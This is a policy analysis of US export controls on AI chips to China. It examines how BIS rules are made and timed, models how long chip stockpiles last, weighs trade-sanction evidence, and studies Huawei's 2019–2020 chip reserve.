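# Does Chinese Chip Stockpiling Justify Faster and Stricter AI Export Controls?

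## How chip export controls are made and when they take effect

Export controls on AI chips require companies to get government permission before selling certain processors to buyers in certain countries. The United States has applied these controls to China since 2022 and revised them every year since. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces them.

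A control usually takes months to prepare, so Chinese companies that see one coming can stockpile, which means buying more than they currently need because they expect to lose supply. The warning period runs from when buyers first expect a control until it applies to them. Many analysts conclude that controls should come sooner and cover more. Whether BIS can act sooner depends largely on procedure.

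### The chips and who makes them

An AI chip is a processor that does many simple calculations at once. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs), which speed up drawing images and also suit deep learning, the method behind the current AI boom. The circuits are on a piece of silicon called the die, and stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside it supply it with data. Nvidia's H100, for instance, has one die and five memory stacks, according to the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. The processor sits idle while it waits for data, so the memory matters nearly as much as the die. *Where the Chips Fall*, a guide from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), puts modern HBM at 3.35 terabytes a second, compared with 25 gigabytes a second for conventional memory.

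Developers link thousands of these chips to get compute, the processing capacity for training and running AI models. *The Right Time For Chip Export Controls* (Rasser and Wolf, 2022) cited a trend in which the compute used for a model's final training run doubled about every ten months. Compute also has military uses, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) listed in the first broad chip rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022): planning and logistics, autonomous systems, signals intelligence, jamming, and design calculations for nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles. The rule's most concrete example was China's National University of Defense Technology, which had put American processors into two supercomputers that BIS believed served nuclear weapons work. That example concerns supercomputers generally, and the machines predate the AI boom.

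No country controls the whole chip supply chain. American firms, mainly Nvidia and AMD, design the leading chips, and factories in Taiwan make most of them. Two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, had 91 percent of the HBM market in 2023, according to CSIS. Rasser and Wolf reported that companies in the United States, Japan and the Netherlands supply about 90 percent of the machines needed to make advanced chips. Washington's export controls therefore require either the agreement of other governments or a law that applies to factories in their countries.

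### What a control consists of

The basic tool is the licence requirement, under which an exporter must apply to BIS before shipping a listed item. Officials from the Defense, Energy and State departments also review the application, and BIS has 90 days to decide or refer the matter to the President. These details come from *Advanced Semiconductor Export Controls*, a December 2024 report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. Under a "presumption of denial", the application fails unless the applicant provides enough evidence to overcome the presumption. This is close to a ban, but officials still decide case by case, and an administration can allow a sale without changing the list of controlled chips.

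Some controls apply to specific buyers. The Entity List names foreign organisations, and exports to them need a licence. A committee of several departments adds names by majority vote and removes them only by unanimous vote. The list's weakness is that it can omit companies closely tied to listed ones. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), a briefing for Congress, described unlisted Chinese firms that could keep buying American equipment.

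The foreign direct product rule extends US controls to items made abroad, even if they never enter the United States. It covers an item that is the direct product of specified US technology or software, or that comes from a plant whose essential equipment is such a product. Every chip factory uses some American equipment, so, as Rasser and Wolf put it, the 2022 version brought every leading-edge GPU on the planet under US control.

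BIS also needs a way to say which chips count as advanced. Since October 2023 its main measure has been total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length of each operation

Bit length is the number of binary digits in the numbers that the chip handles, and a multiplication followed by an addition counts as two operations. A chip that does twice as many 8-bit operations as 16-bit ones gets the same score either way. BIS adopted the measure in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) after companies complained that they could calculate the previous one in several ways. It added a second measure, performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the die in square millimetres. For chips meant for data centres, the 2023 thresholds were these:

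| Category | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| Higher | 4,800 or more | any |
| Higher | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| Lower | 2,400 to below 4,800 | 1.6 to below 5.92 |
| Lower | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to below 5.92 |

Nvidia designed the H20 for China after these thresholds came out. The chip performs 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of 148 × 16 = 2,368. Tom's Hardware's *No, Nvidia Isn't Breaking GPU Sanctions Against China, Says Analyst* lists the same TPP and a density of 2.9. The H20 misses the third row of the table only because its TPP is 32 points too low, and the fourth row only because its density is too low. It therefore needed no licence under these thresholds. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* reports that the later H200 has more than six times the H20's processing power, which puts it far above every threshold.

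### From first draft to enforcement

The October 2022 rule is the best documented example of how a control is made. BIS officials told GAO that they received information from the National Security Council in January 2022 and started work on the rule that spring. They took technical advice from the Energy Department and consulted a standing committee that includes industry members. The White House budget office then reviewed the draft and circulated it to six departments. So for about half a year, a growing number of officials and some people in industry knew at least part of what was coming. GAO's account contains no evidence that Chinese buyers learned of the rule this way, but their suppliers had a commercial reason to follow its progress.

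Talks with allies involve even more people before a rule is issued. Rasser and Wolf reported that White House officials had been discussing limits on chipmaking equipment with The Hague and Tokyo since President Biden took office in January 2021, more than a year and a half before the rule.

Officials also gave public hints. BIS speakers said at the agency's 2022 conference that more controls on China were coming. On 16 September 2022, three weeks before the rule's release, National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan said that the United States should keep as large a lead as possible in certain technologies. BIS later described this speech to GAO as a preview of the rule. The press can also give advance notice without official help. The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* alerted readers to the November 2026 rule shortly before BIS released it.

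Some of these signals are much more useful to buyers than others. Someone who heard Sullivan's speech could guess that BIS might restrict AI chips, but not which ones or on what date. The published rule specifies both, so if there is a delay before it takes effect, buyers know exactly which products to order and how long they have.

The grace period has varied widely. In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) applied the equipment controls on the day of release, the limits on Americans' support for Chinese chipmaking five days later, and the new foreign direct product rules after two weeks. Most provisions of the October 2023 rules took effect about a month after release. For the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, BIS gave companies 120 days to comply with most of it. The remote-access rule of November 2026 took effect on publication, three days after it was filed for public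 inspection, but data centres already serving Chinese companies got a 90-day grace period, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026).

The Congressional Research Service says that firms may learn from the slow process that controls are coming, and may then stockpile. It adds that general licences, which let some trade continue after a control starts, could help them do so. The general licence of October 2022 let foreign companies keep assembling and testing advanced chips in China until April 2023, but it is a poor example of this because BIS excluded deliveries to end users in China.

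### Which legal instrument is fastest

A proposed rule is the slowest option. BIS publishes a draft, collects comments, and then issues a binding rule, so buyers can read the planned thresholds well before they apply. BIS has used this method where delay did little harm. In the 2010s, when it took over certain goods from the stricter arms-export regime, it generally published proposals first. Those goods were already controlled, so nobody could buy them freely in the interval.

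An interim final rule becomes binding before the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has considered public comments. This saves months of public consultation, but drafting still takes months, and BIS can include a grace period. BIS (2024) described its chip and equipment controls since October 2022 as a series of such rules.

The drawback is that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) must correct mistakes in its rules after they take effect. One commenter on the 2022 rule pointed out that a clause on tungsten deposition machines included equipment that factories had used to make older chips for more than two decades. BIS narrowed the clause a year later in *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023). Companies also told GAO that they had too little time to understand the rules, and some stopped exporting until they did.

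BIS's fastest tool is the "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement on one company without a published rule. One of the new provisions in the 2022 rule allows oral notice if written notice follows within two working days. Outsiders may hear of a letter only when the recipient discloses it. BIS can send one while the grace period of a published rule is still running. But a letter binds only its recipient, so a competitor with a similar product can keep selling until it gets its own letter. A letter also doesn't shorten the time officials spend deciding whether to send it.

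A savings clause exempts goods already in transit. In 2022 the clause covered shipments that were on the dock, aboard a carrier or on their way to a port on 7 October, provided that they left before 7 November. A new order placed on 8 October did not qualify. A savings clause is therefore much less useful for stockpiling than a grace period of the same length.

### Did BIS choose speed to prevent stockpiling?

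GAO reported that BIS issued its three main rules of October 2022 and October 2023 as interim final rules for national security and foreign policy reasons and "to avoid stockpiling of controlled items". GAO was repeating BIS's explanation and did not assess whether the rules achieved their aims.

The rules themselves only partly support this explanation. In 2022, BIS cited "immediate concerns" about what China intended to do with the chips and machines, and said it was skipping a comment period on equipment because of the "urgent need" to counter China's actions. It did not give stockpiling as a reason for acting immediately.

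The argument appears a year later, in BIS's reply to a commenter who wanted longer delays before rules take effect. BIS wrote that a six-month delay in 2022 would have given Chinese users time to acquire key chipmaking equipment and to stockpile parts and components for future supercomputers, but it did not say how much they would have bought. The reply is good evidence that BIS had come to see the danger, but weaker evidence of its reasons in 2022, and it concerns a delay after publication more than the choice to skip a proposed rule. BIS also conceded in the reply that longer delays help companies comply, and it settled on 30 days for most of the new provisions.

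In the companion rule on equipment, BIS told companies surprised by the breadth of the 2022 controls that officials had signalled such controls in speeches that year. Its claim that everyone had fair notice is hard to reconcile with its argument that buyers must not have time to prepare.

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts BIS rules from the usual requirements to publish a proposal, take comments and delay the effective date. BIS can therefore publish a control and enforce it the same day without citing stockpiling as a legal justification, so any grace period is a policy choice. The exemption does not shorten the drafting, the review by other departments or the talks with allies. In 2022, these steps took far longer than the two weeks between the controls' release and their last effective date.

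### Main dates, 2019 to November 2026

Most of the dates up to September 2025 follow the Congressional Research Service. The list includes the main decisions to loosen controls.

- May 2019: BIS puts the Chinese technology company Huawei on the Entity List.
- May 2020: BIS extends the foreign direct product rule to chips made abroad for Huawei.
- August 2022: BIS sends letters requiring Nvidia and AMD to obtain licences for their most powerful AI chips.
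- October 2022: BIS issues the first broad controls on AI chips, supercomputers and chipmaking equipment for China.
- October 2023: BIS tightens the chip thresholds, introduces TPP and revises the equipment controls.
- December 2024: BIS adds controls on HBM and further equipment, and puts 140 more organisations on the Entity List.
- January 2025: BIS issues the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for AI chips. It announces in May that it will not enforce it.
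- April 2025: BIS requires a licence for Nvidia's H20.
- August 2025: BIS approves H20 sales to China.
- December 2025: President Trump approves sales of the H200 to China.
- November 2026: BIS issues the rule on Chinese companies' remote access to chips in data centres abroad.

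## The stockpiling argument and the arithmetic behind it

The argument for faster and stricter controls is about what Chinese buyers do while officials are still preparing a control. It has four premises:

1. Buyers foresee a control before it applies to them.
2. They stockpile during the warning period.
3. The stock offsets the control for long enough to matter.
4. A faster or broader control would have prevented this at an acceptable cost.

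Customs records and company accounts can show whether buyers rushed to place orders. Showing that the stockpile mattered is much harder, because that depends on what the buyers did with it and what else they could have bought. The last premise concerns a control that nobody issued, so any judgment about it is an estimate. Advocates often have good evidence that buyers rushed to order, but treat the other premises as obvious.

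### Who makes the argument and who rejects it

*Biden's Final Export Control Salvo Misfires* (Welch and Schneider, 2024) presents a conversation recorded the day BIS released its controls on HBM and further chipmaking equipment. Jordan Schneider, who hosts the ChinaTalk podcast, gave the rules a C+ at best and called their delayed release "deeply harmful". Greg Allen of CSIS thought them stronger than the 2023 rules but said that Chinese stockpiling had to count against them. He said that Chinese customers and their suppliers look for loopholes all the time, while the US government updates its controls once a year.

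Greg Allen blamed the slow pace on consultations with other departments, industry and allies. He wanted BIS to demand less proof before acting. He said an agency can withdraw a suspected spy's security clearance without waiting for a conviction, whereas BIS treats Huawei's chip plants as innocent until someone shows that they make advanced chips. Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, said a plant buys its machines before it makes chips, so by the time anyone has proof, the plant already has most of its machines.

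Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude AI models, has made a similar case to Congress. In *Countering China’s Challenge to American AI Leadership*, Tarun Chhabra, the company's head of national security, told a Senate subcommittee that the Biden administration's work with allies on equipment controls had not been "decisive or rapid enough" to prevent stockpiling (Chhabra, 2025). He criticized both the speed and the strictness of the controls, but he didn't say in the testimony how much stockpiling each change would have prevented.

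Anthropic's other statements rely less on stockpiling. The policy paper *2028* (2026) calls for tighter controls because Chinese developers obtain chips through smugglers and foreign data centres, and because the equipment controls have gaps. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, recommends working with China on AI safety while "holding the line on export controls" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). A reader could agree with all of this and still doubt that stockpiling has done much harm.

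Nvidia opposes tight controls. Semafor's *Anthropic looks to chip and energy strength to secure American AI dominance* reported that Anthropic's support for stronger chip controls put it at odds with Nvidia and Microsoft. Critics mainly argue that controls speed up Chinese chipmaking, though CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* replies that replacing foreign suppliers was official Chinese policy by 2015.

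CSIS's *Balancing the Ledger* warns that, under the controls, American firms stand to lose revenue in China that funds their research on next-generation technology. It also describes Chinese countermeasures. In May 2023 Beijing barred operators of key infrastructure from buying memory chips from the American company Micron, and that July it began to require licences for exports of gallium and germanium, two metals used in chipmaking. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* questions the goal of the controls, which it traces to a belief that the first country to build something like human-level AI wins.

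Most of these objections concern whether the cost of controls is acceptable, and would apply equally to a control that took effect immediately. They have little bearing on whether buyers stockpile. *Balancing the Ledger* itself reports that Chinese chipmakers went on a "shopping spree" for Dutch and Japanese equipment before those countries' controls fully applied.

Both sides have money at stake. Nvidia earns revenue from every chip it is allowed to sell to China. Equipment makers benefit from slow controls in particular, because customers who expect a ban place extra orders before it takes effect. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, which would be weaker rivals with less compute. According to Chhabra, it has also turned away some business by refusing, since September 2025, to serve companies anywhere in the world that are majority-owned by firms based in China. These interests don't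 settle who is right, but they are a good reason to prefer shipment data to either side's summary of it.

### Speed and strictness

A faster control has the same scope but takes effect sooner, because officials shorten the drafting, the grace period or both. A stricter control covers more products, buyers or countries, or has fewer exceptions. Sales figures alone often can't show whether a control was too slow or too lenient.

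In Patel's account of the equipment market, Chinese buyers panicked when the October 2022 rule came out, then found that they could still legally buy most of what they wanted, and their purchases surged. Issuing the same rule earlier would not have stopped purchases that it allowed. Greg Allen described purchases in the same market that buyers made because they expected future controls, which an earlier rule could have stopped. Both kinds of purchase appear in the accounts as higher sales to China.

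Imposing the eventual control earlier could have stopped the purchases it would have blocked, but only a broader control could have stopped the purchases it would have allowed.

Making the first control broader can also have some of the same effect as imposing it faster, because products that BIS would otherwise add later are controlled earlier. If BIS had included HBM in the October 2022 rule, Chinese buyers would have had 26 fewer months to stockpile it.

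But broad controls usually take time, because the more products and countries a rule covers, the more departments, companies and governments want a say in it. The ChinaTalk speakers disagreed about whether this is unavoidable. Greg Allen said that controls must be multilateral, because otherwise foreign suppliers fill the gap. Schneider thought that Washington could apply the foreign direct product rule on its own authority and threaten foreign companies with fines in the billions. He thought the Biden administration had chosen not to because it valued cooperation with allies. On Greg Allen's view, a government has to give up some speed or some breadth, while on Schneider's it can have both if it accepts strained relations with allies.

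### Finished chips, components and equipment

A stockpile's value depends on what is in it. A finished AI chip keeps working for years after its owner loses access to new ones. When the stockpile runs out, the owner's data centres keep running but stop growing, while competitors elsewhere install better chips.

The main disadvantage of older chips is that it takes more of them, and more electricity, to do the same work. Chinese operators can cope with this better than most. Chhabra reports that China added more than 400 gigawatts of net generating capacity in 2024, over ten times what the United States added, and that it keeps large reserves. A Chinese company can therefore run outdated chips where an American one might struggle to find the power.

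Components behave differently because a factory uses them up. Each HBM stack goes into one processor, so at five stacks per H100, a million stacks would be enough for 200,000 chips. The scarcest part limits production, so a company with memory for 300,000 processors but dies for 200,000 can make only 200,000. A stock of memory is therefore of little use to a company that can't get dies. Components also become outdated. Patel said in December 2024 that Nvidia, Google and Amazon no longer wanted HBM2E, an older generation of the memory.

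Equipment is the most valuable thing to stockpile because a machine keeps producing chips for years. If a company installs machines just before a ban and they make 100,000 chips a year, after five years it will have made 500,000 chips and will still have the machines. Governments can weaken this stockpile after the sale by restricting the spare parts and servicing the machines need, but they can do little to weaken a stock of finished chips. Machines also take time to install. Greg Allen said Chinese customers of ASML, the Dutch maker of lithography machines, were buying them faster than they could put them to use.

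Chhabra testifies that equipment is the more durable source of leverage because buyers can potentially stockpile or smuggle finished chips, but also complains that allied controls came too late to prevent stockpiling of equipment. Both claims can be true if the leverage lies in the full set of tools. A chip plant needs many types of machine, and a buyer who has stockpiled most of them still depends on foreign suppliers for the rest.

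Russia's experience with missile parts is a poor guide to how long Chinese stocks will stay useful. Its missile industry held foreign electronic parts when Western governments imposed sanctions in 2022. Each missile uses up parts, as each AI chip uses up memory, but a missile's design stays the same for years, and a guidance chip from 2015 steers it as well as a new one would. A stock of missile parts therefore keeps nearly all its military value until it runs out, whereas an AI developer's stock loses value as rivals buy newer hardware.

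### How long a stock lasts

Demand for AI chips grows quickly, so a stock runs out sooner than its size suggests. Let S be the stock in years of purchases at the current rate, and suppose that planned purchases grow g-fold a year. After t years the buyer wants to purchase at g^t times the current rate. Adding up these planned purchases from the cut-off to time T gives (g^T − 1)/ln g, where ln is the natural logarithm. The stock runs out when that total reaches S:

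(g^T − 1) / ln g = S

Solving for T gives:

T = ln(1 + S × ln g) / ln g

If purchases would have doubled every year, g is 2 and ln g is about 0.693. One year's stock then lasts ln(1.693)/0.693 = 0.76 years, or about nine months. Two years' stock lasts ln(2.386)/0.693 = 1.25 years, or about fifteen months. The second year's worth of chips adds only six months, because by then the buyer wants far more chips each month.

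This table gives the result in months for other rates of growth:

| Growth of planned purchases | One year's stock | Two years' stock | Four years' stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 24 | 48 |
| 1.5-fold a year | 10 | 18 | 29 |
| 2-fold a year | 9 | 15 | 23 |
| 3-fold a year | 8 | 13 | 18 |

S and g have to be in the same unit, and compute is a better unit than the number of chips. Next year's chips will each do more computation than this year's, so counting chips overstates the size of an older stockpile.

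The formula also connects the warning period to the size of the stock. A buyer who orders at twice the normal rate for six months collects half a year's stock, if growth over that period is small enough to ignore. With purchases doubling yearly, that stock lasts about five months. With one month's warning, the same buyer collects a twelfth of a year's stock, which lasts about one month. The stock therefore lasts about four months less, and the control starts five months earlier, so the buyer runs short about nine months sooner. This calculation supports acting quickly, but it assumes that suppliers can double their deliveries. If they have already sold everything they can make, a long warning helps the buyer much less.

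A stockpile lasts longer when companies can also get chips elsewhere. If domestic or smuggled chips cover half of planned purchases, one year's worth of stockpiled chips lasts fifteen months instead of nine, the same as two years' worth would without those other chips. Companies can also ration chips or give them to their most important projects first.

T means something different for each kind of stock. For finished chips, it is the date when the owner can no longer expand as planned. For components, it is when production stops, unless the factory finds another supplier. For equipment, it is when a chipmaker can no longer add machines on schedule, though its existing ones continue to produce. Greg Allen estimated that Chinese companies had bought three to five years' worth of equipment in advance. Equipment purchases grow much more slowly than AI chip purchases. If they grew 10 percent a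 year, an illustrative rate, that stock would last 2.6 to 4.1 years.

Whether nine or fifteen months matters depends on what the controls are for. *Balancing the Ledger* describes the Biden administration's policy as one for five years or longer, and nine months is 15 percent of five years. Anthropic hopes that tighter controls and measures against copying American models could give American developers a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. Nine months is a large part of a lead that size. But a month of extra chips doesn't translate directly into a month of progress, since talent, data and research methods matter too.

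The effect of a stockpile also depends on whether Chinese factories can replace the foreign chips before it runs out. If they can, buyers may never feel the full effect of the control; otherwise they feel it later. An analysis that Anthropic cites expected Huawei to produce 4 percent of Nvidia's total compute in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. On those figures, a stock of finished chips mostly postpones the shortage. The comparison overstates China's shortfall, because Nvidia supplies the whole world and Huawei mainly has to supply China, but a 25-fold or 50-fold gap is large enough that the conclusion still holds.

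### What traders did before other barriers

Afesorgbor (2019), in *The impact of economic sanctions on international trade*, compared the effects of threatened and imposed sanctions from 1960 to 2009. The study used a gravity model, which predicts trade between two countries from factors such as the size of their economies and the distance between them, to estimate how far sanctions moved trade from its expected level. Imposed sanctions reduced trade, while threats increased it, even for food and medicine. Afesorgbor suggests stockpiling as a possible reason, which fits the result, but trade totals don't show why people bought.

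Kevin Allen estimated the size of the effect in a 2019 economics dissertation, *Winning the War*, using 852,469 yearly observations of exports from one country to another. The data cover 180 countries from 1950 to 2005. The model controls for lasting features of each pair of countries and for anything that affected a country's overall trade in a given year. When an exporting country threatened sanctions, its sales to the target were 43 percent higher than the model otherwise predicted (the estimated coefficient was 0.359, and e^0.359 − 1 ≈ 0.43). The threatened countries also bought 42 percent more from major trading partners that took no part in the dispute.

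If chip buyers purchased 43 percent extra for one year, they would collect 0.43 years' stock, enough for four and a half months if demand doubled yearly. This is not a forecast, because the dissertation's sanctions include travel bans and cuts in foreign aid, and yearly data can't show whether the extra trade came before or after a particular threat. Oddly, too, sanctions that exporting countries actually imposed had no statistically significant effect on their sales. The figure for purchases elsewhere may be more relevant to chip controls. It suggests that a threat from one government also sends buyers to other suppliers, which a faster American rule does not restrict.

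Research on tariffs offers better evidence on timing. Before China joined the World Trade Organization, the United States decided every year whether to renew China's normal tariff rates. Using monthly data, Alessandria, Khan and Khederlarian (2024) found in *Taking Stock of Trade Policy Uncertainty* that imports rose before each decision and fell after renewal. From peak to trough, the swing in trade was 62 percent of the possible tariff change, so a possible increase of 30 percentage points went with a swing of roughly 19 percent. Importers stockpiled even though they thought non-renewal was unlikely, with an estimated probability of about 3.2 percent a year. An earlier working paper by Alessandria and colleagues (2019) found more stockpiling in goods that are easier to store. Chips are easy to store because they are small, valuable and slow to decay, even if they go out of date.

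*Tariff Front-Running* (Carreras-Valle and Lee, 2026) tracks individual American companies before the tariffs of 2018 and 2019. The government began its investigations about a year before the tariffs took effect, and companies' imports and inventories began to rise at about the same time. Companies also bought more of the same products from countries that the tariffs did not target. This is the behaviour the stockpiling argument predicts, although a tariff investigation is much more public than the drafting of an export control.

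Chip buyers facing a ban have more reason to hurry than importers facing a tariff, because if they wait too long they may get nothing, rather than just having to pay the tariff. Stockpiling before a chip control could therefore be heavier than these studies suggest, at least where buyers have enough money and suppliers have enough chips.

The best evidence against the stockpiling argument comes from Russia. *Threat of Sanctions* (Egorov, Korovkin and colleagues, 2025) combined Russian customs records with a list of import sanctions by nine governments, which has about 72,000 entries, each for one product from one country. It compared goods about to be sanctioned with other goods over the same months, accounting for changes in demand for each product and for shocks to a whole supplying country, such as boycotts. For sanctions imposed after April 2022, imports fell many months before the sanctions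 applied, and they also fell for goods that seemed at risk but were never sanctioned. Those sanctions and the fear of them reduced Russia's imports by almost $36 billion in 2022 and 2023, or about a month and a half's worth, and two-thirds of the loss was in goods that remained legal.

So an expected barrier can reduce trade as well as increase it. The difference is probably mainly due to the sellers, since a buyer can stockpile only if someone is willing to sell. After the invasion of Ukraine, many Western companies had reasons to leave Russia early. Chinese chip buyers have usually been eager, and suppliers of chips and equipment have generally wanted to keep their Chinese customers. Patel said that the equipment makers' revenue from China had risen greatly since October 2022.

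### Do threats of control cause the buying?

If threats of controls increase purchases, critics can say that Washington creates the stockpiles it complains about. Greg Allen himself said that Chinese companies bought the equipment because they expected future controls. Without years of speeches, leaks and partial rules, they would have had less reason to buy so far ahead.

The stockpiling objection is right that companies buy earlier when they expect controls, but it is weaker on how many chips they get in total. Suppose a company plans to buy one unit of compute this year, two next year and four the year after. Without controls, it gets seven. If it expects a ban at the end of this year and doubles this year's orders, it gets two, which is one more than under a surprise ban on the same date but far fewer than seven. The worst result for Washington is to threaten a ban and not impose it,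 because the company then gets all seven units, one of them early. Stockpiling is therefore a reason to avoid long warnings and empty threats, but it does not show that Chinese companies would have had fewer chips without controls.

Advocates reply that the problem is imposing controls in many small steps. Schneider's summary of the conversation compares this to removing puzzle pieces one at a time, which gives China time to replace each piece. A single broad control, issued without notice, would be hard for buyers to anticipate and would leave them little to stockpile afterward.

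The Russian data support this reply. Governments suddenly imposed 86.6 percent of the sanctions on the list in the first two months after the invasion, and Egorov and colleagues found no unusual movement in those imports beforehand. Later sanctions were much easier to predict, because most of them covered products that another government had already sanctioned. Traders learned this pattern, and their response before each new wave grew stronger over time. In Russia that response was a fall in trade, but chip suppliers who want to sell would tend to use the same foresight to rush sales through before new controls.

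But a war gave those governments the motive and political support to act almost overnight, and BIS has had no such occasion with China. Surprise is also hard to repeat. Chinese companies have watched Washington add controls repeatedly, and even a small risk can prompt stockpiling. American importers in the 1990s stocked up against a risk of only about 3 percent a year. A company that has already lost access to one product will suspect, even without a leak, that a similar one is next, though secrecy can still hide the date and details.

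A broad first rule doesn't lose its effect this way, since a buyer can't stockpile what it already blocks. Its drawback is that officials must decide what to include before they know which products will matter. If they include too much, companies lose harmless sales and allies have more reason to object. The cases therefore have to cover both what officials could reasonably have known at the time and what later turned out to be important.

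### Four questions for each case

Each case from Huawei's reserve onwards has to answer the same four questions.

1. How long did buyers have warning? The period starts when they first had good reason to expect a control, which can be long before publication. Choosing that date involves some judgement.
2. How much did they buy beyond their normal needs? In a market that doubles every year, a doubling of sales may be ordinary growth. A later fall in purchases is better evidence that buyers pulled demand forward. Greg Allen predicted such a fall for equipment, while Patel expected Chinese spending to hold up for longer.
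3. What did the stock do for them? It may have kept a product on the market, trained an AI model or given a domestic supplier time to catch up. It may also have sat in a warehouse and gone out of date.
4. Would an earlier or a broader control have changed the result? Speed and breadth need separate answers, and each answer has to allow for what buyers could have obtained from other suppliers.

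## Huawei's chip reserve, 2019 to 2020

Huawei makes smartphones and the equipment that runs mobile networks. Its design unit, HiSilicon, designs many of its chips. Until 2020, Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), the world's largest contract chipmaker, made nearly all of the chips HiSilicon designed. The United States cut off most of Huawei's supply of advanced chips in three steps between May 2019 and August 2020. CSIS's *In Chip Race, China Gives Huawei the Steering Wheel* says Huawei had built up a two-year supply by then. That estimate is plausible for Huawei's network equipment but not for its phones.

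### Three controls in fifteen months

Huawei had good reason to expect US restrictions. In April 2018 Washington imposed export controls on ZTE, a Chinese rival, and late that year Canada arrested Huawei's chief financial officer, Meng Wanzhou. Huawei started stockpiling right after the arrest, according to a Nikkei report summarised in Thurrott's *Huawei’s Plan for the U.S. Blacklisting?* BIS put Huawei and 68 of its foreign affiliates on the Entity List on 16 May 2019. Huawei therefore had five or six months of warning, or thirteen counting from the ZTE controls.

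The listing took effect at once, but BIS issued a temporary general licence that let suppliers maintain existing Huawei networks and support existing phones. It extended the licence several times, the last time to 13 August 2020, according to Visual Compliance's *Temporary General License* (2020).

Huawei built its reserve mainly through a gap in the listing rather than through this licence. The listing covered only goods subject to US export rules, which did not apply to many chips that American companies made abroad. CSIS reports that Intel, Qualcomm and Xilinx kept selling Huawei many types of advanced chip. TSMC and other foreign plants could also legally make the replacements that HiSilicon designed for American chips.

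On 15 May 2020, BIS extended the foreign direct product rule to chips that Huawei designed. It allowed deliveries until 14 September for chips already in production by 15 May. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, BIS said it wanted to protect foreign chip plants that had already started work on Huawei's designs. Huawei had four months to collect those chips, but new orders came too late. TSMC stopped taking new Huawei orders, according to a Nikkei report cited by Fortune (2020). Taiwanese media also reported a $700 million Huawei order at TSMC that month, which would have added to Huawei's reserve only if production had begun by 15 May.

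The May rule still let Huawei buy ready-made chips from foreign companies. BIS ended this on 17 August 2020 by extending the rule to other companies' chips made with US technology. The new rule took effect the same day (Best, Dayanim and colleagues, 2020, *Commerce Simplifies—But Expands—the Foreign Direct Product Rule for Huawei*). By then, Huawei had had 15 months since its original listing to buy ready-made chips, including three after the May rule.

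### What Huawei bought

Huawei's audited accounts give a better idea of its buying than press reports do. The figures below, in billions of yuan, come from its *2019 Annual Report*, *2021 Annual Report* and *2023 Annual Report* (2024).

| Year | Raw materials at year end | All inventories at year end | Cost of goods sold during the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 35.4 | 94.5 | 375.6 |
| 2019 | 58.5 | 165.4 | 456.6 |
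| 2020 | 89.2 | 167.3 | 460.0 |
| 2021 | 91.6 | 161.1 | 250.9 |
| 2022 | 87.7 | 162.9 | 271.4 |
| 2023 | 73.4 | 154.3 | 282.7 |

Raw materials are the most useful line in Huawei's accounts for estimating its chip reserve because they include parts the company has bought but not yet used. Huawei's inventories and contract costs totaled 167.4 billion yuan at the end of 2019, and almost a third of that was finished goods. Caixin's *Huawei Has a Sanction-Proof Pile of Processors, but They Won’t Last Long* (2020) mistakenly gave the whole total as the value of the company's chips and other components.

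Huawei's stock of raw materials was worth two and a half times as much at the end of 2020 as at the end of 2018, while its cost of goods sold rose by only 22 percent. If the stock had grown at the same rate as the cost of goods sold, it would have been worth about 43 billion yuan at the end of 2020. It was worth 46 billion yuan (roughly $7 billion) more than that, which is a rough estimate of the chip stockpile. The estimate could be too high, because raw materials include screens and casings as well as chips, and Huawei also kept spare stock because of the pandemic. It could also be too low, because the 2018 figure may already include some early stockpiling.

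The accounts also show that Huawei cannot have had two years' supply of everything, because its raw materials would have lasted a little over two months at the 2020 rate of sales. It could still have held two years' supply of a few important chips, as press reports describe. CnTechPost's *Huawei has stockpiled US chips for 2 years' use including Intel CPU* (2020) cites Nikkei's sources as saying that Huawei had one and a half to two years' supply of Intel processors for servers and Xilinx programmable chips for base stations, the radio equipment that connects phones to a network.

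The best evidence on TSMC's deliveries is an October 2020 Bloomberg report, republished by TechCentral. TSMC began increasing production of Huawei's main base-station chip in late 2019 and shipped more than two million before the September deadline. TSMC executives at one point wondered whether they had underestimated global demand. Bloomberg relied on unnamed sources, and TSMC and Huawei declined to comment.

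Chinese operators had built 690,000 5G base stations in about a year, and Huawei was winning more than half of their orders. If we assume for illustration that each station needed three of these chips, two million would supply about 670,000 stations, or nearly two years of Huawei's share at that pace. Bloomberg's sources expected the stock to last through at least 2021.

Huawei needed far more chips for its phones. It sold 240 million phones in 2019, so two million phone processors would have lasted three days. Phone chips also go out of date faster, and TSMC only began making its most advanced chips in 2020, so Huawei had little time to stockpile them. Analysts told Caixin in June 2020 that Huawei's custom chips would last at least until the end of the year. *Huawei's plan to stockpile chips didn't pay off* (Barrett, 2021) quotes an estimate from Counterpoint, a market research firm, that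 the stock would run out in the first half of 2021.

The reserve was expensive. Barrett reports that the rush to buy chips helped cut Huawei's cash flow by 61.5 percent in 2020, to $5.4 billion. Huawei's *2020 Annual Report* also shows an inventory write-down of 11.3 billion yuan, made because the controls had left the company with materials and half-finished goods that it might not be able to use.

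### How Huawei made the reserve last

Huawei made its chips last longer by selling parts of its business. In November 2020 it sold Honor, its cheaper phone brand, and it later sold a server business that used Intel processors. According to CSIS, this saved chips for network equipment and expensive phones.

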